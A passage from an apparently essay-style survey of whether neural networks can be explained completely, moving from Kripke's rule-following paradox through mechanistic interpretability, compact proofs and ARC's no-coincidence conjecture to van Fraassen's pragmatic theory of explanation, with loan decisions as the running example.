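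Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to give up the search for a fact about the individual. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. The philosopher David Lewis replied to the sceptic that addition is the better candidate for what she meant because it is more natural than quaddition, which needs an extra clause. Critics doubt that Lewis's idea of naturalness, which he developed for properties such as electric charge, extends to mathematical functions.

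### A network that adds

Some of this changes if a network is doing the adding. A network that accepts two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and prints a number has 10,000 possible inputs, and its weights determine the output for each, including sums that nobody has asked for yet. An engineer can enter 68 and 57, and if the network prints 125, it doesn't compute quus. She could also test all 10,000 pairs, and the resulting table would be an exact account of the network, whatever anyone means by "plus". A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, but the number is still finite if the input has a maximum length, and the weights still determine every output if the software makes no random choices.

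The network also doesn't have to interpret anything, because it only carries out arithmetic. The regress threatens someone who consults a rule and has to decide what it requires. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where other people can correct one's answers and ask for reasons. If so, Demichelis is right that the network consults no rule when it applies "wolf". But a rule can still describe the network's behavior, just as an equation can describe the orbit of a planet that doesn't consult it. "It answers 'wolf' when the bottom of the picture is pale" describes the classifier in this way.

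The finitude problem remains, but it is fairly harmless. If the network gives the right sum for all ten thousand pairs, its outputs fit both addition and a function that equals addition for inputs up to 99 and gives 5 for anything larger. Choosing between the two doesn't affect any output of this network, though it would matter to someone building a larger version.

In practice, people know a large network only from a sample of its answers, so the sceptic's question is serious. Nobody really believes that a person means quus, but *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports something like it in language models. Models trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly always right within that length and failed abruptly beyond it, although the rule for adding is the same for longer numbers.

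In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. At 35 digits it got 39 right. The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of those tested and may do better. Still, the results show that it is risky to infer a network's procedure from its correct answers. Lewis's preference for the more natural function does not remove this risk, because training may produce a network that computes the less natural one. An ordinary experiment with longer sums was enough to reveal the problem, however.

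### What counts as an error

The weights don't determine which function the makers of a network wanted it to compute, or therefore what counts as an error. Wittgenstein observed that people talk about a machine as if all its future movements were already inside it, forgetting that its parts can bend, break or melt. Kripke made a related point against the idea that a machine could determine what "plus" means. As *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) reconstructs his argument, every physical computer can break down, so anyone who wants to say which function it computes has to set the breakdowns aside. But to recognise a breakdown, one must already know which function the machine computes. Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates this with Kripke's function "quus", which matches addition for small numbers and otherwise gives 5. If a machine prints 5 where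 we expected a large sum, it could be a faulty adder or a working "quadder", and no physical feature of the machine determines which it is. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues, against this view, that the usual definition of physical computation avoids this circularity.

The file of weights settles part of the dispute. If the calculation in the file gives 125 and a server prints 5, the server has run the file incorrectly. If the calculation itself gives 5, the server has run it correctly, and whether 5 is an error depends on what the makers wanted. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defines miscomputing as computing in a way that violates a norm. A machine with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. The weights of a trained network don't supply that norm on their own.

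If the snow classifier's job is to recognise animals, for example, it makes a mistake when it calls a husky in snow a wolf. If its job were to detect snow, the same weights would be giving the right answer under a badly chosen label. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a classifier that relied on the snow, so it worked for their purposes.

A refused loan applicant therefore can't learn from a complete account of the weights whether the lender's program made an error in her case. She also needs to know what the lender wanted the program to do. This is a reason to doubt that an explanation can be final, but not that it can be exact. The lender can answer much of her question by writing down, before using the program, which applicants the program is supposed to approve.

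### Where the regress stops

An explanation of a network is still a text that people have to understand. A reader could ask for an interpretation of "income", "short" or "because", so the regress might seem to return. Demichelis takes the regress from the *Blue Book*, a set of notes that Wittgenstein dictated to students in the 1930s. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein traces it to a misunderstanding. If some interpretation can make any action accord with a rule, another can make it conflict with the rule, and then nothing counts as obeying or disobeying. He takes this to show that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an *interpretation*". For example, a walker who has grown up with sign-posts usually goes where one points without choosing between theories of what it means.

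*The Paradox in PU § 201* reads § 201 as an attack on the idea that understanding always requires interpretation. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, objects that the section undermines itself, so nobody should read it as opposing a definite theory of rules. The section does not support the claim that every explanation needs a further explanation on either reading.

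In section 87, Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. A listener could ask what he means by "Egypt" and "Israelites", and eventually what he means by "red" and "dark". Wittgenstein answers that an explanation has to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, "not every one that I can imagine". An applicant told that her credit history is too short may well need to know how many years would be enough, but she doesn't need a definition of a year.

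This answer works less well for networks than for people. We can ignore most of the doubts we could raise about another person's words, because we learnt the words in similar ways. *Concept Alignment* asks whether we can make the same assumptions about an AI system that uses English, and the snow classifier is a good reason for caution. Fifteen of the twenty-seven students didn't mention snow before they saw the explanations, although nobody would normally need to explain that "wolf" doesn't mean snow. Someone explaining a network has to look for misunderstandings that hardly ever arise between people, which makes the work longer but not endless.

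If the regress did rule out complete explanations of networks, it would also rule out complete explanations of human decisions. A bank manager who refuses a loan because of a short credit history can't fully define "short". If the applicant keeps asking why four years is too short, the manager will run out of answers, as Wittgenstein expected to when he wrote "my reasons will soon give out." Demichelis accepts the parallel and calls our use of language a black box. So his argument gives us no reason to expect less from an explanation of a network than from one like the manager's, which is the kind people accept, dispute and act on every day.

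The network is easier to check in one respect, since anyone with access can rerun it with a longer credit history. But the manager can change how she uses "short" if someone objects, whereas, as Barman and colleagues point out, a model under test is only compared with a fixed record of past judgements.

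## The view that a model can be explained completely

The case for complete explanation begins with the fact that researchers can change any part of a network and rerun it. Those who make this case are realists in the philosophical sense, meaning they hold that there is a fact about how a trained network computes its outputs, regardless of who is asking or why. They also hold that an explanation can state this fact in full.

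A neural network's computation is finite, and every step is exactly defined. A researcher can find out by experiment what the output would have been had one neuron stayed at zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare her to a physicist who knows all the fundamental forces and can see and move every atom. If she still doesn't understand the network, it isn't because there is some part she can't observe or change.

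### From a trace to an explanation

In one sense, anyone who can record a model's computation already has a complete explanation of every output. The record of every step for one input is called a trace, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. If a lender's program counts points, for example, the trace for an applicant with a high income and a short credit history might record one point for income, none for history, a total of one, and an approval because one point is enough. A trace for a large image classifier would be just as complete, but nobody could read it all, and it wouldn't help anyone understand the output for another picture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a trace as an explanation, but a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Since complete explanations in this sense already exist, realists only have to show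 that good ones do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, rather than the product around it, which may include other software or several models. It must refer to things that really exist, which rules out the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. It must give the causes step by step, which rules out correlations and general laws. The law that metals expand when heated, for example, applies to a hot rod but omits the atoms vibrating further apart. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show it to be wrong. The goal is what they call the ur-explanation, an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it acquired in training. To see how close a researcher's explanation comes to this ideal, they would compare the values it predicts at each layer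 with the values in the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give reasons to expect a better explanation than a trace. Networks do well on examples that were not in their training data. Memorising can't produce this, so the network must contain regularities, and a description that uses them can be much shorter than a list of cases. They also borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of our best scientific theories in predicting new results would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. A network also predicts new cases well, so its internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including after she intervenes on them, the explanation probably describes what the network does.

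This argument is weaker when applied to networks than when applied to explanations of them. The newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" also did well on unseen messages, because it used a regularity that was specific to that collection of messages and had nothing to do with religion. An explanation that has to be right at every layer, and stay right under intervention, can't succeed by relying on a regularity like that.

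The argument also doesn't show that people could understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important for the behaviour of such a network, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they don't argue for either form, and they say both would be false if networks relied on "alien concepts" that nobody could grasp, however good the explanation.

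### Measuring an explanation by a proof

A researcher who has found a plausible mechanism still needs to know how much of the network it accounts for. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Someone who doesn't understand the network can prove such a bound by running the network on every possible input, but the proof will be enormous. Knowing how the network works lets a researcher handle many inputs at once, which should make the proof shorter. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part reduces accuracy as much as it possibly could. Gaps and mistakes in the explanation therefore lower the accuracy the researcher can guarantee.

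Gross and colleagues tried to explain very small transformers completely. Transformers are the kind of network behind language models. Each network received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, analyzed one in detail, and checked that the rest worked the same way. A transformer contains attention heads, which set how much weight each item in the input gets. These networks had one head, and the weight it gave a number rose by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. With 12, 40, 7 and 39 as input, roughly three quarters of the weight would go to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The network then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weight, so its answer is 40.

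They wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this account to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

| What the proof uses | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetical operations | Numbers left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (tries all 16.8 million inputs) | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| The network's division into separate pathways | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
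| The whole account, in its most successful version | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to find by observation to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right as far as it goes. This is close to a measure of what the explanation leaves out. Knowing about the pathways cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation saved much less computation and lowered the guarantee by a further twenty-five points, because the explanation treats some small effects in the network as zero, which isn't quite true. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

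On this measure, an explanation would be complete when it gave a short proof that guaranteed nearly all of the 99.92 per cent. Gross and colleagues didn't achieve this, even for a network whose mechanism can be described in two sentences. They attribute the shortfall to what they call structureless noise. Replacing several parts of the network with simplified versions introduced small errors, which hardly mattered in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, whereas the worst case is 100, and the gap can be far larger when errors pass through several multiplications. In one case the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors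 don't build up.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. But what the test establishes depends on which theorem they prove. A proof of accuracy doesn't establish which wrong number the network gives in the other 0.08 per cent of cases, and someone with a complaint about one of those cases would want to know.

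### No coincidence without a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped to fund the work on compact proofs, deals with noise differently. Its researchers presume that errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and they try to find every such reason. This works only if the reasons exist, so ARC relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 3s, but mathematicians believe it because a figure of eleven per cent, say, ought to have an explanation, and there is no sign of one.

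The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture that somebody could prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, arrangements of simple logic gates that shuffle strings of 0s and 1s so that no two inputs give the same output. Take a circuit *C* that works on strings of length 3*n*, and let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in a thousand of producing an output that does so too. We would expect about a thousand hits. The chance of none at all is roughly

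(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ *e*^(−2ⁿ),

which for *n* = 10 is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every digit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which receives a circuit *C* and a hint π, such that

for every *C* with P(*C*), some short π makes V(*C*, π) = 1;

for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits *C*, no π makes V(*C*, π) = 1.

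"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The hint serves as the explanation. Every circuit with the surprising property has a hint that V accepts, but very few random circuits do.

To refute this conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checking program fails, either by missing some circuit that has the property or by accepting too many random ones. That would imply that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, because if P equalled NP a program could check the property directly, without a hint. The conjecture would also be pointless if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, and Jacob Hilton of ARC writes that ARC would then have to abandon it. That now looks unlikely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson,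 2025) cites a proof that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent. Hilton also explains how surprising a coincidence has to be before it needs an explanation. Ten binary digits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so about ten of them will be one-in-a-hundred coincidences that need no explanation.

For ARC, the surprising property of a trained network is that it makes far fewer errors than a random one. ARC says it may stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture is false. Dunbar and Aaronson likewise argue that the conjecture's failure would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should then expect to find some inside AI models. They propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, in which the surprising property is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. They also work out which random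 networks behave randomly enough for this to be surprising.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not explain a loan decision to the applicant. It would show only that a hint exists, and people might not be able to read the hint. ARC accepts this. It wants to understand networks "in their entirety", but it says that it doesn't need explanations people can follow, since a computer will use them to estimate, for example, how often a model will do something dangerous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hope for an explanation that people can understand.

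The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a more practical goal of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton and his colleagues estimated the average output of wide networks of a simple type more accurately than sampling did, without running the networks. But these networks had random weights and were untrained. Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the rest to be much harder. Michael Winer, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate.

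Winer also argues that how a network works could stay hidden even if anyone can read its weights. Most cryptographers, he writes, believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no observer with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If somebody did this to a network's weights, they would have an explanation of the network, but nobody else could extract it, even by reading every number and rerunning every step. ARC's way around this is to watch the training and record each structure as it forms.

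In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, separates the question of whether an explanation exists from how hard it is to find. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of mathematical problem by running it, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks an explanation that would allow this very likely exists, because people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result in mathematics and physics. He puts the chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the networks at less than 50%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from ambitious reverse engineering, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone who shares Christiano's view that the explanation exists could make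 the same decision, because it depends on how much effort the work takes and how soon it will be useful.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often try to explain models they shouldn't be using. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough for a person to read, so that the model is its own explanation. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On records from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

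Rudin also argued on logical grounds that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. But a rule can match a program on every input without being the same program, as "Approve anyone with a high income or a long credit history" does for the points-counting lender. Rudin's practical point still holds, since the explanations companies offer for large models are approximations, and an applicant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.

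The main dispute is whether making a model readable worsens its performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it may, and they call the loss an interpretability tax. Rudin denies that there is any general trade-off, at least for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts, such as those in a loan application. In a 2022 survey of the field, she and her colleagues added that what makes a model readable depends on the subject, so there is no single test. A decision tree is a simple type of model, but one with thousands of branches is as opaque as many networks.

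Her approach has had less success with pictures and text. She and her colleagues built a bird classifier that justifies its answers by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones. But the similarity scores come from a neural network, which itself needs explaining. Nobody has written a readable list of rules that can do what a large language model does. Rudin's advice for these models amounts to not using them where the stakes are high.

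If the lender follows the advice and publishes its program, an applicant has an exact and complete account of the lending rule. But the program doesn't show her why the lender uses this rule rather than another. If a training procedure produced the rule from old loan records, the reason lies in those records and in the objective the lender set. A realist can reply that these are further things to explain, and that somebody could explain them too.

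She also can't learn from the program what "income" stands for. The program receives a 1 or a 0 as its first input and another as its second. It treats them alike, so swapping the labels "income" and "credit history" would not change the computation. Whether a freelance translator's irregular earnings count as a high income depends on the application form and on whoever fills it in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a value inside a network represents something if it carries information about that thing, if the network uses this information, and if the value could be wrong. An engineer can check that the program uses its first input by looking inside it, but she has to look at the applicants to find out whether that input carries information about people's earnings, or is wrong about this applicant's.

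### One true decomposition

Unlike the lender's program, a large network doesn't come with its parts already marked, yet realists often write as if there were one correct way to divide it up. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that nobody has shown this. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher chooses settings that affect how many features she gets, so she may find a single feature with one choice and several narrower ones with another. She has no principled way to decide between them. Researchers usually regard this as a fault in the tool, but Williams and colleagues suggest that the mistake may be expecting a single right answer.

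Williams and colleagues compare studying networks to biology, where one scientist studies a neuron firing and another studies the membrane channels that open and close to make it fire. Both describe mechanisms, and neither description is the real one. Which level matters depends on the scientist's goal. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches a unique "real" structure.

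Ayonrinde and Jaburi had already granted much of this. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what she wants to do with it, and that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has assumed something about how networks store information. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They still conclude from the argument about miracles that the ur-explanation is unique. That argument gives a reason to think that an explanation which predicts every layer is roughly true, but it doesn't establish uniqueness, because two different explanations could both predict every layer.

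The biological example itself gives realists a better reply. The accounts of the neuron and its channels are both true and consistent with each other. A network can likewise have several true descriptions at different levels of detail while there is still a fact about how it works. Two contradictory descriptions that no experiment could tell apart would threaten that claim. But an experiment can tell the two lenders' programs apart. An engineer can overwrite the running total in the program that counts points and watch the decision change, while the program that checks income first has no total to overwrite. Researchers have begun to test, on small networks, whether real networks always allow an experiment like this.

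Researchers can use compact proofs to compare two decompositions without first settling which is true, since one may give a shorter proof or a better guarantee. But this ranking also depends on which property they want to prove. The decomposition that gives the shortest proof of a lending network's accuracy may be of little use for proving that the network ignores an applicant's age.

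## The view that an explanation is complete when it answers the question asked

Even realists concede that the best account of a network depends partly on what people want to know about it. According to the pragmatic theory of explanation, which starts from this point, an explanation is always an answer to someone's question, and it is complete when it answers that question.

### What a why-question asks

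The best-known version of the theory is in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an extract from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). He compares being an explanation to being a son. A man is a son because of his relation to his parents. In the same way, a description of an applicant, such as "her credit history was short", becomes an explanation when it answers a question about her.

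The same words can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only if the alternative was giving it back. The alternatives a questioner has in mind are called the contrast class.

She also has a type of reason in mind. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. He is probably being cheeky, since his father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors. But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father is afraid that he has caused a short circuit, this is exactly the answer he needs. Van Fraassen calls this part of the question the relevance relation. He writes a why-question as

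*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩,

where *P* is the topic (the fact the question is about), *X* is the contrast class, which includes *P*, and *R* is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Anyone who gives it is committed to the truth of *P* and *A* and the falsity of the other members of *X*, and *A* has to be a reason of the type that *R* specifies.

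Van Fraassen defines a complete answer as any statement that implies a direct answer, and a partial answer as any statement that a direct answer implies. If someone asks whether you can get to Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "you can get there by ferry" is a partial answer. "You can do both, and don't miss the ferry ride" is a complete answer with something added. Completeness in this sense is a logical relation between an answer and a question, so it doesn't depend on how much of the world the answer describes or how the listener feels about it.

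### Questions about one refusal

Suppose the two-input lender, which approves anyone with a high income or a long credit history, refuses an applicant who has neither. Her neighbour has a high income and an equally short history, and gets a loan. The applicant might ask any of these questions:

| Question | Alternative she has in mind | Complete answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the lender refuse me? | It approves her | She has neither a high income nor a long history, and the lender requires at least one |
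| Why did it refuse me and not my neighbour? | It refuses the neighbour instead | The neighbour has a high income and she doesn't |
| Why does the lender use credit history? | It uses income alone | The lender's reason for choosing the rule, such as evidence from old loans |

Her short credit history is part of the answer to the first question but not the second, because her neighbour's is just as short. The program itself doesn't answer the third question.

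Some questions have no answer because they rest on a mistake. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than another person with a low income and a short history, somebody should tell her that it refuses everyone in that position. Other questions have no answer because nobody knows of a relevant difference. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and his brothers don't, a doctor can reply that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club had untreated syphilis, the doctor can't say why only he got paresis.

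A complete answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Janet's sex seems to help explain her rejection, but it becomes irrelevant once we learn that she applied to the history department, which admits men and women at about the same rate.

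The same reasoning applies to our twenty-year-old applicant. Her age made a refusal more likely, but anyone who knows her income and credit history can work out the decision without knowing her age, so "because she is twenty" is a worse explanation of the program's output than "because she has a low income and a short history". Her age becomes relevant again when the court asks about discrimination. Van Fraassen admits he has less confidence in these criteria than in the rest of his theory, and offers no formula for weighing them against each other.

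### Do the answers add up to a whole?

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, defends a view on which these answers would be parts of one complete explanation. His example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, which had causes in turn. Lewis calls this whole structure the causal history of the crash, and he holds that people explain the crash by giving some information about that history. On his view, the whole explanation would be the whole truth about the history, which is more than anyone could ever know or convey.

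Lewis holds that every answer to a why-question is partial. There is always more to say about why a car crashed, whereas "Professor Plum" may be a complete answer to the question of who committed a murder. People use contrasts to show which part of the causal history they want. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause if he had gone to one of the other places, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

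*Probability, explanation, and information* (Railton, 1981) calls the whole explanation the ideal explanatory text. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Railton's account as holding that a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about the contents of this text. A short remark can therefore be a real explanation, and there is no sharp line between explaining and failing to explain.

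Van Fraassen denies that the answers are parts of a single explanation. In *The Scientific Image*, he borrows the example of a fatal road accident from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A doctor blames multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the corner. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the accident need not have happened if drivers could have seen round the corner. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the same about better brakes. Van Fraassen argues that nobody can combine these answers, because that would mean holding the brakes fixed and varying them at the same time.

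He also considers an omniscient being with no particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer any question, but no why-question would ever arise for it. He concludes that this information is "in and by itself, not an explanation".

I think Lewis has the stronger argument about the road accident. The planner and the carriage-builder can both be right, and we can write down both of their claims. The example shows that they are asking different questions, but not that the facts behind their answers fail to form a whole. The disagreement about the omniscient being is partly about the word "explanation", since Lewis and van Fraassen agree that the information exists and that people only ever ask for some of it.

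Neural networks are unusual because part of the whole causal history is available as a trace. On Lewis's view, the trace covers one stretch of that history completely. On van Fraassen's view, it is information from which people can draw explanations. The full history of the refusal is much longer and includes the lender's choice of rule and whatever left the applicant with a low income.

### The theory in explainable AI

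Pragmatic ideas reached explainable AI partly through computer scientist Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to each other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws three main findings from the review. People want contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened instead of another. They expect the explainer to select one or two causes from a very large number. Explaining is also social, so a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes and answers follow-up questions. People are especially likely to ask for an explanation when something seems abnormal to them.

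Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most explainable AI methods, such as LIME, build a simplified model of the original instead of answering the question a person asked. An expert can use the simplified model much as an engineer uses Newton's physics, knowing roughly where it stops working, but a loan applicant doesn't know its limits, so it may mislead her.

They also point out that a feature attribution contains a hidden contrast. To measure how much someone's salary mattered to a loan decision, a program has to compare it with some other salary, and it is unclear which one to choose. For the two-input lender, the choice changes the result. The bank's earlier result, −½ for each input, came from comparing the refused applicant with someone who has both qualifications. If the bank compares her with her neighbour instead, income gets −1 and credit history gets 0. Both attributions are correct,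 but they answer different questions, and she can't tell from the numbers alone which question the bank asked.

Counterfactual explanations make the contrast explicit. The method of Wachter and colleagues searches for an altered applicant *c* using the formula

arg min over *c*, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*).

Here *x* is the real applicant's data, *f*(*c*) is the model's output for the altered applicant, *T* is the output she wanted, and *d* measures how far *c* is from *x*. A large λ forces the model's output to match *T*, and the formula selects the closest altered applicant to the real one that achieves this. In van Fraassen's terms, *T* supplies the contrast, while *d* helps determine which reasons she hears. If two more years of credit history counts as a smaller change under *d* than £15,000 more income, she will hear about her credit history. Mittelstadt and colleagues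 note that the program can compute such a counterfactual exactly, without using a simplified model, but that it may involve something the applicant doesn't care about.

The philosopher Andrés Páez argued more radically in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the field should aim at understanding, and could therefore relax the requirement that an explanation be strictly true. He thought many machine learning models make that requirement impossible to meet. Idealised models that are false in some details do help scientists understand gases better. But scientists usually know which details are false, whereas a refused applicant usually can't tell which parts of an explanation are false.

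In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) distinguishes explaining a system from revealing how it works. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, which holds that thoughts never pass from one person to another. Each person forms her own thoughts in response to what others say. Someone who explains a decision reformulates what she has already communicated so that her listener can make sense of it. She doesn't describe her neurons, and she may not describe the thinking that led to the decision. Esposito thinks it is a double standard to demand more of machines. For her, an explanation succeeds if the listener "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate", and it may use different information from what the machine used.

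Esposito is right that an explanation can be good without matching the program's process. "The lender requires a high income or a long history" is a good explanation even if the program works by adding up points. But her test for success is too easy to pass. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her postcode, which the program never sees. This explanation passes the test because the applicant can respond to it, object to it and elaborate on it. She may even move house because of it, which won't change the lender's decision. Esposito wants explanations to let people verify and contest what a machine has done, but they can do this only if they correctly identify what made a difference to the output.

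### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a similar objection to van Fraassen's theory as a whole. In their example, which Lloyd and Anderson describe, someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on any other day of the year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as relevant, and an astrologer may be able to derive the date from it. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that almost anything can explain almost anything unless van Fraassen limits what can be a relevance relation.

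Kitcher and Salmon (1987) also argue, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, that adding such a limit would force van Fraassen to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which he denies. Salmon held that science explains by uncovering the mechanisms that produce what we observe. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), he wrote that to explain is "to open the black boxes nature presents to us".

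Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already stated a limit. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context determines relevance only among the factors that pass this test. Since current science doesn't recognise astral influence, he would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon do. Lloyd and Anderson add that we can find out which relations are objective only through our best theories. They accept that, on this defence, people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astrology ought not to reject the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also defends van Fraassen, and argues that someone can accept his theory of explanation without sharing his doubts about scientific realism.

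For a small program, this dispute makes little practical difference. The two-input lending program receives only an income and a credit history, so an applicant's star sign can't be a reason for its output, even if the person asking is interested in astrology. An engineer can test any proposed reason by changing that input and running the program again. The applicant's question determines only which facts about the program she needs to hear. The view that an explanation is complete when it answers the question therefore depends on something like realism about models to distinguish true answers from convenient ones, so it doesn't really compete with realism.

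Finding out what is relevant is harder in a large network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Finding activations that predict when it will refuse doesn't show that changing them would make it refuse. Even if changing them makes refusals more common on average, that doesn't show whether the chatbot would have refused a particular request that got round the safeguards. Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as if it established another. Joshi and colleagues name van Fraassen among the sources of the recent turn towards judging interpretability by its usefulness. They think choosing the right question is only the first step, because the evidence may still fit several answers.

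### Useful answers and satisfying ones

If an explanation is an answer to a person's question, the obvious way to check whether it is complete is to ask whether it satisfies her. Nothing in van Fraassen's theory supports this test, but it may tempt designers of explanation software because it is easy to do.

Pragmatic theories can use a better measure. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, propose that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve her goals:

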